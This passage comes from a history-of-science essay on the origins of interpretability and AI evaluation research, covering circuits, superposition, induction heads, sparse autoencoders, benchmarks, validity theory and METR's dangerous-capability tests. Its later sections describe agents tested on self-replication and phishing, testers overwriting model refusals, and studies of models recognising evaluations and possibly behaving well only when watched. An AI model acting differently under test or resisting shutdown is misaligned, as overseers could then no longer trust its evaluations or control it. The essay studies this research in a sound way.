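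The weights supported the same conclusion. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, with a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each one. For a simpler detector with the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when small pieces of curve line up. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by setting every weight of an artificial curve detector by hand. *Zoom In* had already reported that such a reconstruction closely imitated the original. This is strong evidence about one small part of one network, and Olah and colleagues admitted that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about what a whole model does.

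The methods draw on neuroscience. Olah and colleagues call the use of natural images, artificial stimuli and tuning curves "classic methods from visual neuroscience", and they cite David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1962 work on the visual cortex of cats. They thank the vision scientist Brian Wandell for urging them to rely less on tuning curves and more on families of neurons. Their term for a pattern that recurs in many circuits, "circuit motif", comes from systems biology.

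### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Some neurons were hard to interpret this way. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images optimized to activate it contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny hoods, so it isn't detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called neurons with several meanings polysemantic. These neurons are a serious obstacle to understanding circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships.

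A circuit in InceptionV1 suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. A layer of n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere with each other somewhat.

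A made-up layer of two units, whose activity may be positive or negative, can hold three features:

- cat: (0.8, 0.6)
- car: (0.8, −0.6)
- dog: (−1, 0)

The first unit alone cannot distinguish a cat from a car, because its activity is 0.8 for both. A later neuron can distinguish them by adding 0.8 times the first unit to 0.6 times the second. The result is 1 for a cat, 0.28 for a car and −0.8 for a dog, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out cats. But when a cat and a dog appear together, their activities add up to (−0.2, 0.6), and the neuron misses the cat because the result falls to 0.2. This arrangement is useful only if the features that interfere most with each other seldom occur together, and Olah and colleagues stated the same condition for cars and dogs.

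### Language models and induction heads

Several of the Circuits researchers then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, another AI company, and from images to language. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, x, to which every layer adds its results. Components called attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. For a position i and an earlier or equal position j, a head computes

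score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j.

The attention head converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then adds to position i the average of W_O W_V x_j, weighted by those shares. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the two matrix products have separate roles. W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the information comes from, and W_O W_V determines its effect at the destination, so researchers can study each product separately.

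"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" begins with tiny models that contain little besides attention heads. In a one-layer model, each head works as a table of rules such as "after 'keep' and then 'in', expect 'mind'". Because a head stores the two halves of its rules separately, it makes errors that would be baffling to someone who saw only the model's output. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay".

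Models with two layers contained something more powerful. Suppose the text so far is A B A B A. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, copies into each position the token that came just before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Copied from the previous position | none | A | B | A | B |

At position 5 the current token is A, and the induction head in the second layer gives high scores to positions 2 and 4, where the copied token is also A. Both positions contain B, so the head copies B and raises the probability that the next token is B. If a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, positions 2 and 4 each have weight e⁴, about 54.6, and the other three positions each have weight 1. Positions 2 and 4 therefore receive about 97% of the head's attention.

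The rule does not depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. A one-layer model cannot build an induction head this way, because the induction head needs information moved by a head in an earlier layer. The researchers later found a bug that had distorted one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used information from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism was the same, but the circuit was more complicated than they had first thought.

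In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed during the same period. An architectural change that shifted the timing of one also shifted the timing of the other. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) still described how induction heads emerge during training as poorly understood.

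Elhage and colleagues cited earlier work that had visualized attention and matched attention heads with grammatical structures, and wrote that most of their mathematical observations were not new. They claimed as their own the goal of a complete account of the mechanism. They also discussed the logit lens, a method that reads off a model's provisional prediction at each layer and that came from closer to the classical AI-risk writers. A pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. That community did contribute to the methods, although nothing in Bostrom or Omohundro leads to the logit lens.

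### Sparse autoencoders

Attention layers were easier to interpret than the layers of neurons, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in an ordinary transformer. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting the neurons, and suspected that superposition was the main reason. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, tried to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders.

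A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It receives a list of activations, x, and computes the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on of a large set of candidate features, usually many more than x has entries. No strength may be negative. It then rebuilds x as well as it can by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Call the result x̂. Training minimizes

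loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty simply by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

If the invented layer's activity is (4, 3), it can be described either as the two units with strengths 4 and 3, or as the cat direction, (0.8, 0.6), with strength 5. Neither description has any reconstruction error, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 for the units and 0.5 for the cat feature, so training favors the cat feature. Training uses no information about cats, but the method assumes that each input involves only a few features and that their directions add up. The penalty also causes a small distortion,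 because the loss is lowest when the cat feature's strength is 4.95 rather than the true 5.

The loss, which combines reconstruction accuracy with sparsity, has the same form as one from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to short edges at particular angles. They searched for a set of features that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs using few features for each, and the features they found resembled the cells' preferred edges. Their method, sparse coding, ran a separate search for the feature strengths in each patch. A sparse autoencoder instead learns an encoder that computes the strengths in one pass, which is much faster for the enormous number of activations in a language model.

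The evidence for this line of descent goes beyond resemblance. The title of Bricken and colleagues' report includes "dictionary learning", the established name in signal processing for this family of methods. *Zoom In* thanked Olshausen in 2020, and Olah had presented its ideas at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience in Berkeley, which Olshausen directed. The acknowledgment does not mention sparse coding, so it is evidence of contact but not that anyone borrowed a specific idea. By 2018, language researchers had also made word representations sparse in order to interpret them. The mathematics behind dictionary learning is older than nearly all classical AI-risk writing, though controlled tests are needed to determine whether the features it produces are useful.

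### The older field of language-model interpretability

The Circuits researchers were newcomers when they turned to language. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, told the history from the side of those who were already there, and they began with the confusion over the field's name. They found four uses of the word "mechanistic":

- In its narrow technical sense, it describes research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, linking its input to its output.
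- In its broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals, whether or not it establishes causes.
- In its narrow cultural sense, it means work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- In its broad cultural sense, it takes in all interpretability research, above all on language models.

Whether a paper counts as mechanistic depends on which definition the speaker uses. A causal experiment by a computational linguist meets the narrow technical definition but not the narrow cultural one. Some researchers want a stricter technical standard that requires a complete causal path from input to output. An induction head alone would not meet this standard because it is only one step in the path.

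Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in the Circuits articles. Olah has confirmed more than once that it was meant to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Those heat maps were losing credibility by then, after several papers from 2016 onward had questioned whether they showed what they seemed to show. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that the contrast made sense in 2020 because machine learning still mostly meant computer vision, where the circuits approach was crucial and new. At one leading conference that year, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any conference on computational linguistics.

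Mechanistic interpretability had close predecessors in natural-language processing. By 2016, researchers in that field were publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe list methods that this community used before the Circuits researchers arrived, including attention maps, studies of individual neurons, and probing.

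A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. To find out whether a layer represents parts of speech, a researcher records the layer's activity for many words and trains the probe to tell nouns from verbs. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it, and a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. In some experiments, probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones, which led the field to adopt stricter baselines and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard sparse autoencoders as probes that need no labels and are open to much the same criticism.

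Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a component. To find which part of a model links "nurse" with "she", a researcher runs the model on a sentence about a nurse and saves the activity of one component. The researcher then runs the model on the same sentence with "nurse" replaced by "man", overwriting that component's activity with the saved activity. If this raises the probability of "she", the component carries some of the link. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the first uses on neural networks to Jesse Vig and colleagues, who studied gender bias, and to Atticus Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, had attributed the technique to a 2022 paper. The guide also classed patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper that relied on it.

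This case for precedence is stronger than Biggio and Roli's, which did not extend to photographs that looked unchanged. Researchers were already using probing and patching on language models, often transformers, and the newcomers studied the same kinds of model. Saphra and Wiegreffe do credit the newcomers with some originality. Earlier researchers had described attention heads one at a time, while the work on induction heads explained how a pair of them interact, a result that excited the older community too.

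In their account, the real difference between the two groups was cultural. The newcomers often came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, and had often joined because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong. Some in the wider alignment community opposed publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many established researchers did not know the newcomers existed, and when the newcomers began to publish at conferences, some established researchers complained in public that the results were not new. Many established researchers later adopted the word "mechanistic" anyway, because work under that name was attracting students, funders and enthusiasm.

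Saphra and Wiegreffe both worked in the older field, so they have a stake in this history, as Biggio and Roli have in theirs. Their claims about which work came first rest on dated papers that anyone can check. Their claim about existential risk is less secure, because they offer no survey and point mainly to a training program for newcomers supported by an organization concerned with existential risk. They also classify papers as mechanistic when the lead authors entered the field through the alignment community, which guarantees some association between the mechanistic community and worries about AI risk. It is still plausible that these worries brought people into the community, and the forums where they chose to publish are independent evidence for this.

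### Purposes stated and unstated

The bibliographies of *Feature Visualization*, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Zoom In* contain 102 entries in total, including some repeats, and none is classical AI-risk writing. The closest is a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which *Building Blocks* cites. The papers' techniques came from computer vision, neuroscience and language research, and from the Circuits researchers' own work.

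The problem statement has a more mixed origin. In 2009 researchers already wanted to know what an image classifier had learned, and their interest did not depend on a theory of dangerous machines. But *Building Blocks* adds that human feedback may fail to correct a bad tendency that never shows during training, so people might have to give feedback on how the model reaches its decisions. The article also warns that a model trained this way could learn to look right in the interface without being right. Bostrom's treacherous turn rests on a similar doubt about good behavior under observation, but the article cites neither Bostrom nor MIRI for this, and the similarity alone does not establish that the idea came from them.

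Its acknowledgments make the connection more likely. Olah and his coauthors thank Christiano, Dario Amodei, Daniel Dewey and others for conversations on how interpretability relates to safety, and Dewey had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2022, AI-risk vocabulary was appearing in the main text, when Olsson and colleagues gave mesa-optimization as a reason to study in-context learning. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues and describes a trained model that runs its own optimization, possibly toward a goal its designers did not choose.

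The motive behind the papers is harder to trace, because their stated purpose changed back and forth while Olah remained a leading author. *Inceptionism* presented its techniques as a way to understand networks better and possibly as a tool for artists. *Building Blocks* ended with the hope of "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". Two years later, *Zoom In* compared its program to the microscope and the discovery of cells, and did not argue for it on safety grounds. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues discussed safety in their opening paragraphs, including the safety of powerful models that nobody had yet built.

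Olah's reasons may have changed twice, or they may have stayed the same while the audience changed from readers of a scientific journal to readers of an AI company's own site. The texts are consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires testimony, starting with Olah's own account of where the ideas came from.

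## Evidence from the papers on evaluation

Evaluation research has more mixed origins than adversarial robustness or mechanistic interpretability. Its benchmarks grew out of government-run contests in speech recognition. Its theory of what makes a test valid comes from psychology and education, and its methods for auditing deployed systems come largely from research on bias. But researchers worried about catastrophic risk built some of its best-known tests, especially those for dangerous capabilities.

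### Benchmarks and the common task

In computing, the word "benchmark" first referred to hardware tests that helped buyers choose between machines, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024). AI research benchmarks took shape in the 1980s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) names two central figures, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Jelinek called the approach the Common Task Framework. With DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data, it soon became standard in speech recognition and machine translation.

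In a common task, the organizers define a problem and publish labeled examples that anyone may use to train a system. They hold out other examples as a test set. Each team runs its finished system on the test inputs, and the organizers score every team's answers by the same rule and publish the results. A system that has only memorized its training examples will do badly on the new ones. DARPA's speech program of the 1980s, described in *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010), aimed to recognize continuous speech accurately with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Bell Labs and several other institutions took part. In the 1990s the task changed to retrieving information about air travel.

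With a public score, researchers no longer had to wait for an occasional formal evaluation. They could make a small change to a system, check whether the score rose, and keep the change if it did, which researchers call hill climbing. The framework also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field, because someone else had already chosen the goal and collected the data.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds that the framework substituted concrete learning problems for the grand claims about general intelligence that had dominated early AI. (Bill Highleyman had already outlined many of the framework's principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters.) The founders of AI benchmarking were therefore moving away from the kind of general argument about intelligent machines that classical AI-risk writers later took up.

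The format spread quickly. The Text Retrieval Conference, which began with document search systems, helped speed the development of search engines, according to *Academic competitions* (2023). At about the same time, David Aha, a graduate student, created a public repository of datasets at the University of California, Irvine. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that splitting data into training and test sets was an old practice, but that reusing the same datasets as benchmarks was new and transformed machine learning. ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs published in 2009, became such a benchmark for computer vision, and AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest persuaded much of the field to adopt deep networks. Language models later got their own benchmarks, such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects.

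Benchmarks also become less informative over time. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) lists two causes, overfitting and contamination. Overfitting can occur even if nobody cheats. Suppose that 100 teams enter systems that would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and that the test has 1,000 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the systems make their errors independently, the best of the 100 will probably score about 83%, so a field that always builds on the winner is partly selecting for luck.

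Contamination means that test questions have found their way into the training data. If a model has memorized a fraction f of the questions and would answer the rest with accuracy a, its score is

f + (1 − f) × a.

With f = 0.2 and a = 0.6, the model scores 68% although its real accuracy is 60%. The organizers of a 1980s speech contest could lock the test set away, but a language model trains on a large part of the public internet, where people post benchmarks and discuss the answers.

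A test is saturated when systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, computers took years to match people on ImageNet, but less than one year on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released in 2023 and designed to be hard for AI. Saturation matters especially in safety research because a saturated test of, for example, biological knowledge can show that a model has passed some level, but not by how much.

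Most safety benchmarks have the same parts as the speech contests of the 1980s and clearly borrow their methods. DARPA wanted accurate speech recognition, and the early history of benchmarks shows no sign of concern about machines escaping control. Controlled tests can show whether safety benchmark scores measure anything apart from general capability.

### Validity and audits

A benchmark can produce precise scores that are weak evidence about the property people care about. Psychologists have studied this problem for much longer than computer scientists. They call a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. A test is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when repeated, and it has construct validity if it measures the intended construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the classic paper on construct validity in 1955.

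A made-up example shows how much reliability and validity can differ. Five language models take two versions of a medical exam. Doctors then review 100 of each model's conversations with patients and count how many the model handled well.

| Model | Exam, version 1 (%) | Exam, version 2 (%) | Conversations handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 91 | 70 |
| B | 88 | 89 | 58 |
| C | 84 | 83 | 66 |
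| D | 80 | 81 | 74 |
| E | 76 | 76 | 62 |

The correlation between the two versions of the exam is 0.99, so the exam is highly reliable. But its correlation with the conversations is 0 for version 1 and −0.03 for version 2, so it is nearly useless as a test of skill with patients. What it measures consistently may be memory for textbooks. A hospital that chose model A for its exam score would have missed model D, which was better with patients.

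The same exam could still be a fairly good test for people, because a student who has learned the textbook has usually also spent years in clinical training. Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation organization METR, presumed in an interview that medical and legal exams are decent predictors of how well a person will do the job, but said that they are much worse predictors for models (Filan, 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*).

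*Position* (2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists already know, and borrows a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It separates four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term such as "medical skill".
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, for example "gives advice that a panel of doctors would judge safe and correct".
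3. The instrument is the procedure for measuring it, such as an exam and its scoring rule.
4. The measurement is the resulting number.

The framework helps people see whether they disagree about a definition or about whether an exam fits it.

Other recent calls for better evaluation draw on the same tradition. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) contrasts social scientists, who ask whether a test captures an abstract concept, with computer scientists, who more often ask whether a system meets a metric somebody has already chosen. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation. It cites Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, who showed that measures of fairness often capture something other than what they are supposed to. These works take their basic ideas from psychology, education and political science, and none of those ideas depends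 on an argument about superintelligence.

Interest in testing general abilities wasn't recently borrowed from AI-risk writing either. *AI Evaluation*, a long review, appeared in August 2014, the same year as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It already cited AI competitions, a handbook of human intelligence, a proposed standard measure of machine intelligence and a paper on how to stop researchers from overfitting their evaluations.

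Audits began from a more practical concern, harm to people from systems already in use. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify the gender of people in photographs. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, a difference that an overall average would have hidden. In the same year, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model and report its intended uses and its performance for different groups. In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues described how a company could audit its own systems before releasing them.

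Later work on catastrophic risk used and cited these ideas. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommended that developers have an evaluation team that does not answer to the people building the model, citing Raji and colleagues' paper on internal audits. They cited model cards when they proposed that developers share risk assessments before release. They also hoped that alignment research could develop as fairness research had, with early findings of bias encouraging new areas of study. This is good evidence of descent because the citations appear where the ideas are used. The influence also runs in an unexpected direction, from research on bias in existing products to research on risks from future ones.

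### The first tests for dangerous capabilities

Barnes worked on safety and forecasting at OpenAI for three years and left in the summer of 2022, partly out of a belief that a neutral outside organization should develop evaluations. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, reports that Barnes started one alone that year. The organization, ARC Evals, was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to METR, as the team is now called, its departure from ARC was announced on September 19, 2023, and its new name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, dates from December 4.

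The team first studied whether a model could spread copies of itself across the internet, earning money to pay for the computers it ran on. Barnes told Henshall that they chose this partly because it needed less specialized knowledge than tests for biological weapons, and partly because nobody could simply turn off an AI that could act fully independently. METR gave this second reason at greater length in an early statement, warning that misaligned systems could replicate and resist being shut down, and that it would be hard to put an upper limit on the damage.

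Shutdown was also the subject of MIRI's paper on corrigibility. The connection with classical AI-risk writing is even clearer in the document that made the team known, OpenAI's March 2023 system card, a report on the risks of its new model GPT-4. The system card stated that seeking power is the best strategy for most goals an agent might have, which is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. For this reason OpenAI had given ARC early access to GPT-4, so the team could test whether the model could replicate and acquire resources without human help.

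Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published the team's methods later in 2023 in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They defined autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to make money, use it to obtain computing power, install copies of itself on new machines, and change strategy when a plan fails, all without help. Money and computing power were on Bostrom's list of things that help with nearly any goal. Kinniment and colleagues did not require a system to be able to escape from its developer, because somebody else might steal or leak it.

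"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents, built by connecting GPT-4 or Anthropic's model Claude to programs that let the model run commands and browse the web. Each agent worked on 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. The harder ones included setting up another language model on a rented server and using a fake email to steal a consenting student's university password. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, an agent based on GPT-4 took more than 100 actions. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the university's login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web-hosting site.

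When the models refused to continue for ethical reasons, as they sometimes did, a supervisor replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". The supervisors did this to find out what the models could do, since a refusal only shows what a model is inclined to do. The result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have *tried* to spread. The team chose these tasks because of the instrumental convergence thesis, but the tasks do not test that thesis.

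### From threat models to scores

An ordinary benchmark reports an average over many questions, but a test for danger has to consider the best that a model could do. Let s(e) be a model's rate of success on a dangerous task when testers use a particular method e to draw out its abilities, which may include prompts, tools and extra training. The quantity of interest is

max over e of s(e),

because a criminal, or a later customer, may find a better method than the testers did. The testers observe s(e) only for the methods they try, so their result is a lower bound. Adversarial training has the same difficulty with its inner maximum, which researchers can approximate but not compute. Kinniment and colleagues found evidence that the gap can matter. The released version of GPT-4 completed three tasks that an earlier version had failed, although OpenAI had given it extra training for other purposes.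 They warned that their results could not rule out dangerous abilities in the next generation of models.

In the interview with Filan, Barnes said the team chooses its tasks by starting with a threat model, an account of how something very bad might happen. The team works out what an AI would have to do for this to happen, such as finding criminals who will rent it servers. It then designs safe, repeatable tasks that resemble those activities, and later looks for cheaper tests that predict success on those tasks. Each step loses some realism. In a talk later that year, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes (2024) described the goal as a score that rises as models become more dangerous, with thresholds that indicate when developers need to take precautions.

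That amounts to a demand for construct validity, though without using the term. Barnes compared the team's tasks to job tests, in which a candidate may be lucky or unlucky. This reminded Filan of a problem in social science, which Filan called "not quite construct validity", and Barnes answered with stories from experience about people who had misunderstood survey questions. People who needed an old idea seem to have worked out much of it for themselves, as image researchers did when they rediscovered gradient attacks. But an interview is weak evidence of what someone has read, and METR's researchers may have known more of the older theory than Barnes mentioned.

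The technical parts of these evaluations were mostly not new. The 2023 report lists 20 works, including MMLU and other standard benchmarks, several programs that turn language models into agents, and a method that improves a model's answers by having it reason in writing. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, came from military exercises and computer security. In their 2025 survey, Burden and colleagues name security and biology as the disciplines typical of this kind of evaluation. The combination of these parts was less ordinary. Barnes described a benchmark as usually just a dataset, whereas METR was trying to produce a full protocol, with instructions for removing accidental failures and recognizing when a measurement had gone wrong.

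### Tests for awareness of being tested

A model that can recognize a test may behave differently during it. Shevlane and colleagues listed this ability among nine dangerous capabilities, along with deception, cyberattacks and help with acquiring weapons. They warned that a model might deliberately behave well during an evaluation, and they wanted tests that could rule this out.

An early example of a model suspecting a test came in 2024, when Anthropic hid an irrelevant sentence in a long text to see whether Claude 3 Opus could find it. The model remarked that someone might have put the sentence there as a joke or a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) later measured such detection systematically, using 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, such as people's coding sessions. It asked each of 12 language models up to five yes-or-no questions about every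 transcript. A transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

The standard statistic AUROC summarizes the results. It is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

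Part of this could have come from the style of the transcripts. Every model Li and colleagues checked rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than real conversations with the other models. The identity of the model in the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. They reduced the problem with a correction modeled on one biologists use when combining measurements from different laboratories. The finding that models can often recognize tests doesn't depend on the correction, but small differences between models might.

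*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six models. In all six, a linear probe, a tool from the older language research, could separate evaluation prompts from real-use prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. As with any probe, this doesn't show whether the models use the information. Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence that they do, from other experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals connected with test awareness and the models' safety-related behavior changed.

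In these experiments, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, good behavior during a test is poor evidence of later behavior. But Bostrom's AI needs a goal that conflicts with its makers' wishes and enough understanding to wait for a better moment. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell a test from real use, and deliberately left aside whether models act on it. They also point out that a model can look worse than it is if it misbehaves because it has recognized a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. High scores on their benchmark therefore show that models increasingly meet one condition for a treacherous turn, but not that any model is planning one.

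A system can also behave differently under test without being intelligent. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Shevlane and colleagues mention the scandal as a warning about developers who train models to pass safety tests. An evaluator who had never read Bostrom could have developed the same concern from this case.

The papers' citations suggest that most of them did not develop independently of classical AI-risk writing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* relates its subject to work on AI alignment by Evan Hubinger in 2019 and by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann in 2022. Shevlane and colleagues cite the same 2022 paper for the idea that a model might behave well only while someone is evaluating it. Chan was also an author of the 2023 report on autonomous tasks. Chan, who has since left METR, told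 Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models are cheating more and learning to recognize evaluations.

This inheritance may bias how researchers interpret their results. Transformer describes a 2025 paper that compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of ape language 50 years earlier. Those researchers had hoped to find language and were too ready to see it. The paper argued that people who already expect AI to go rogue might also read too much into ambiguous behavior, particularly since most of the claims came from a small group who knew each other well. It took the risk of scheming seriously and called for stricter experiments. EvalDetectBench partly meets that demand by comparing evaluations with real use and checking whether writing style is a confounder.

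### How much of evaluation began independently

The problem statement in the papers on dangerous capabilities closely follows classical AI-risk writing, although their bibliographies alone would suggest that they did not descend from it. None of the 20 works cited by Kinniment and colleagues is classical AI-risk writing, and the oldest dates from 2021. Shevlane and colleagues cite nothing from before 2016. The main papers on adversarial robustness don't cite classical AI-risk writing either, but in their case this is consistent with the rest of the evidence, since the researchers were trying to stop spammers or to understand image networks.

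The ideas had passed through an intermediate generation of papers. Two of the oldest works in Shevlane and colleagues' bibliography, both from 2016, concern machines that might resist being switched off. Stuart Armstrong coauthored one of them, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, six years after exploring an AI indifferent to its own destruction in *Utility indifference*. The acknowledgments of the 2023 report on autonomous tasks give more direct evidence, since they list as reviewers Nate Soares, the lead author of MIRI's *Corrigibility*, and Carl Shulman, who also wrote about AI risk before 2016.

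The independent part of evaluation looks large when measured by number of papers. Burden and colleagues sorted more than 125 papers on AI evaluation into six groups. They placed 57% in benchmarking and 12% in a group that uses psychological theory to measure underlying abilities, but only 10% in the group that includes tests for dangerous capabilities. They chose the papers for variety rather than at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. They also covered all of AI evaluation, most of which has no particular connection with safety. The proportion descended from classical AI-risk writing would be much higher among evaluations motivated by fear of a catastrophe.

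Some of that work would probably have appeared without help from AI-risk researchers. In June and July 2023, at about the time of ARC's report, other researchers released Mind2Web and WebArena, two benchmarks that test whether language models can carry out tasks on websites. Kinniment and colleagues called these the work most similar to their own, and said their own differed mainly in aiming to measure how close AI was to causing catastrophic harm. Governments and security firms also had ordinary reasons to find out whether a model could help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and they had experts who knew how to test for it.

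It is harder to find a mainstream group that was about to test whether a model could copy itself, earn enough money to keep itself running and avoid being switched off. The community that grew up around classical AI-risk writing supplied the problem statement, the motive and several authors for those tests and for much of the research on whether models recognize evaluations. Their methods came from elsewhere. The papers on validity theory, audits of biased systems and the benchmarks that began with DARPA show no debt to that community. Evaluation is thus a strong case of independent origin in its methods but only a partial one in its purposes, and the tests most specific to AI safety are among those with classical ancestry.

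## Evidence from researchers' testimony and funding records

Chris Olah has given safety and curiosity as his reasons for studying the insides of neural networks. He discussed both in 2021, in two interviews with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization close to the effective altruism movement. He was recalling events up to nine years old for an audience that cared about AI risk, so older documents are a useful check on what he said.

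### Olah's account of his reasons

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah described a route into machine learning that had little to do with AI risk. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years, and he spent about the first year on 3D printers. Just after AlexNet's success, Michael Nielsen, an acquaintance in Toronto who was writing a textbook on neural networks, ran a series of seminars to practice for it. Olah was amazed that networks did things no person knew how to program, and that nobody knew how they worked inside.

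Olah did know people who would later be important to AI safety. His friend Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, gave so much of his small stipend to the charity evaluator GiveWell that he got to know Holden Karnofsky, who was running the Open Philanthropy Project by 2015. The three had dinner in 2012 or 2013, and Karnofsky thought little of the 3D printers. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Karnofsky had recommended machine learning instead, Olah said, "No, not at all."

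Olah then spent two years as an intern at Google Brain, which had about 30 people. Mordvintsev found the first DeepDream images there, and Olah dropped every other project after hearing a talk about them. He also tried to discuss effective altruism with his colleagues, but thought he had only confused them. He was therefore in touch with effective altruists early on, but this is weak evidence that he was interested in AI risk because, according to Transformer, the movement began with a focus on causes such as malaria nets.

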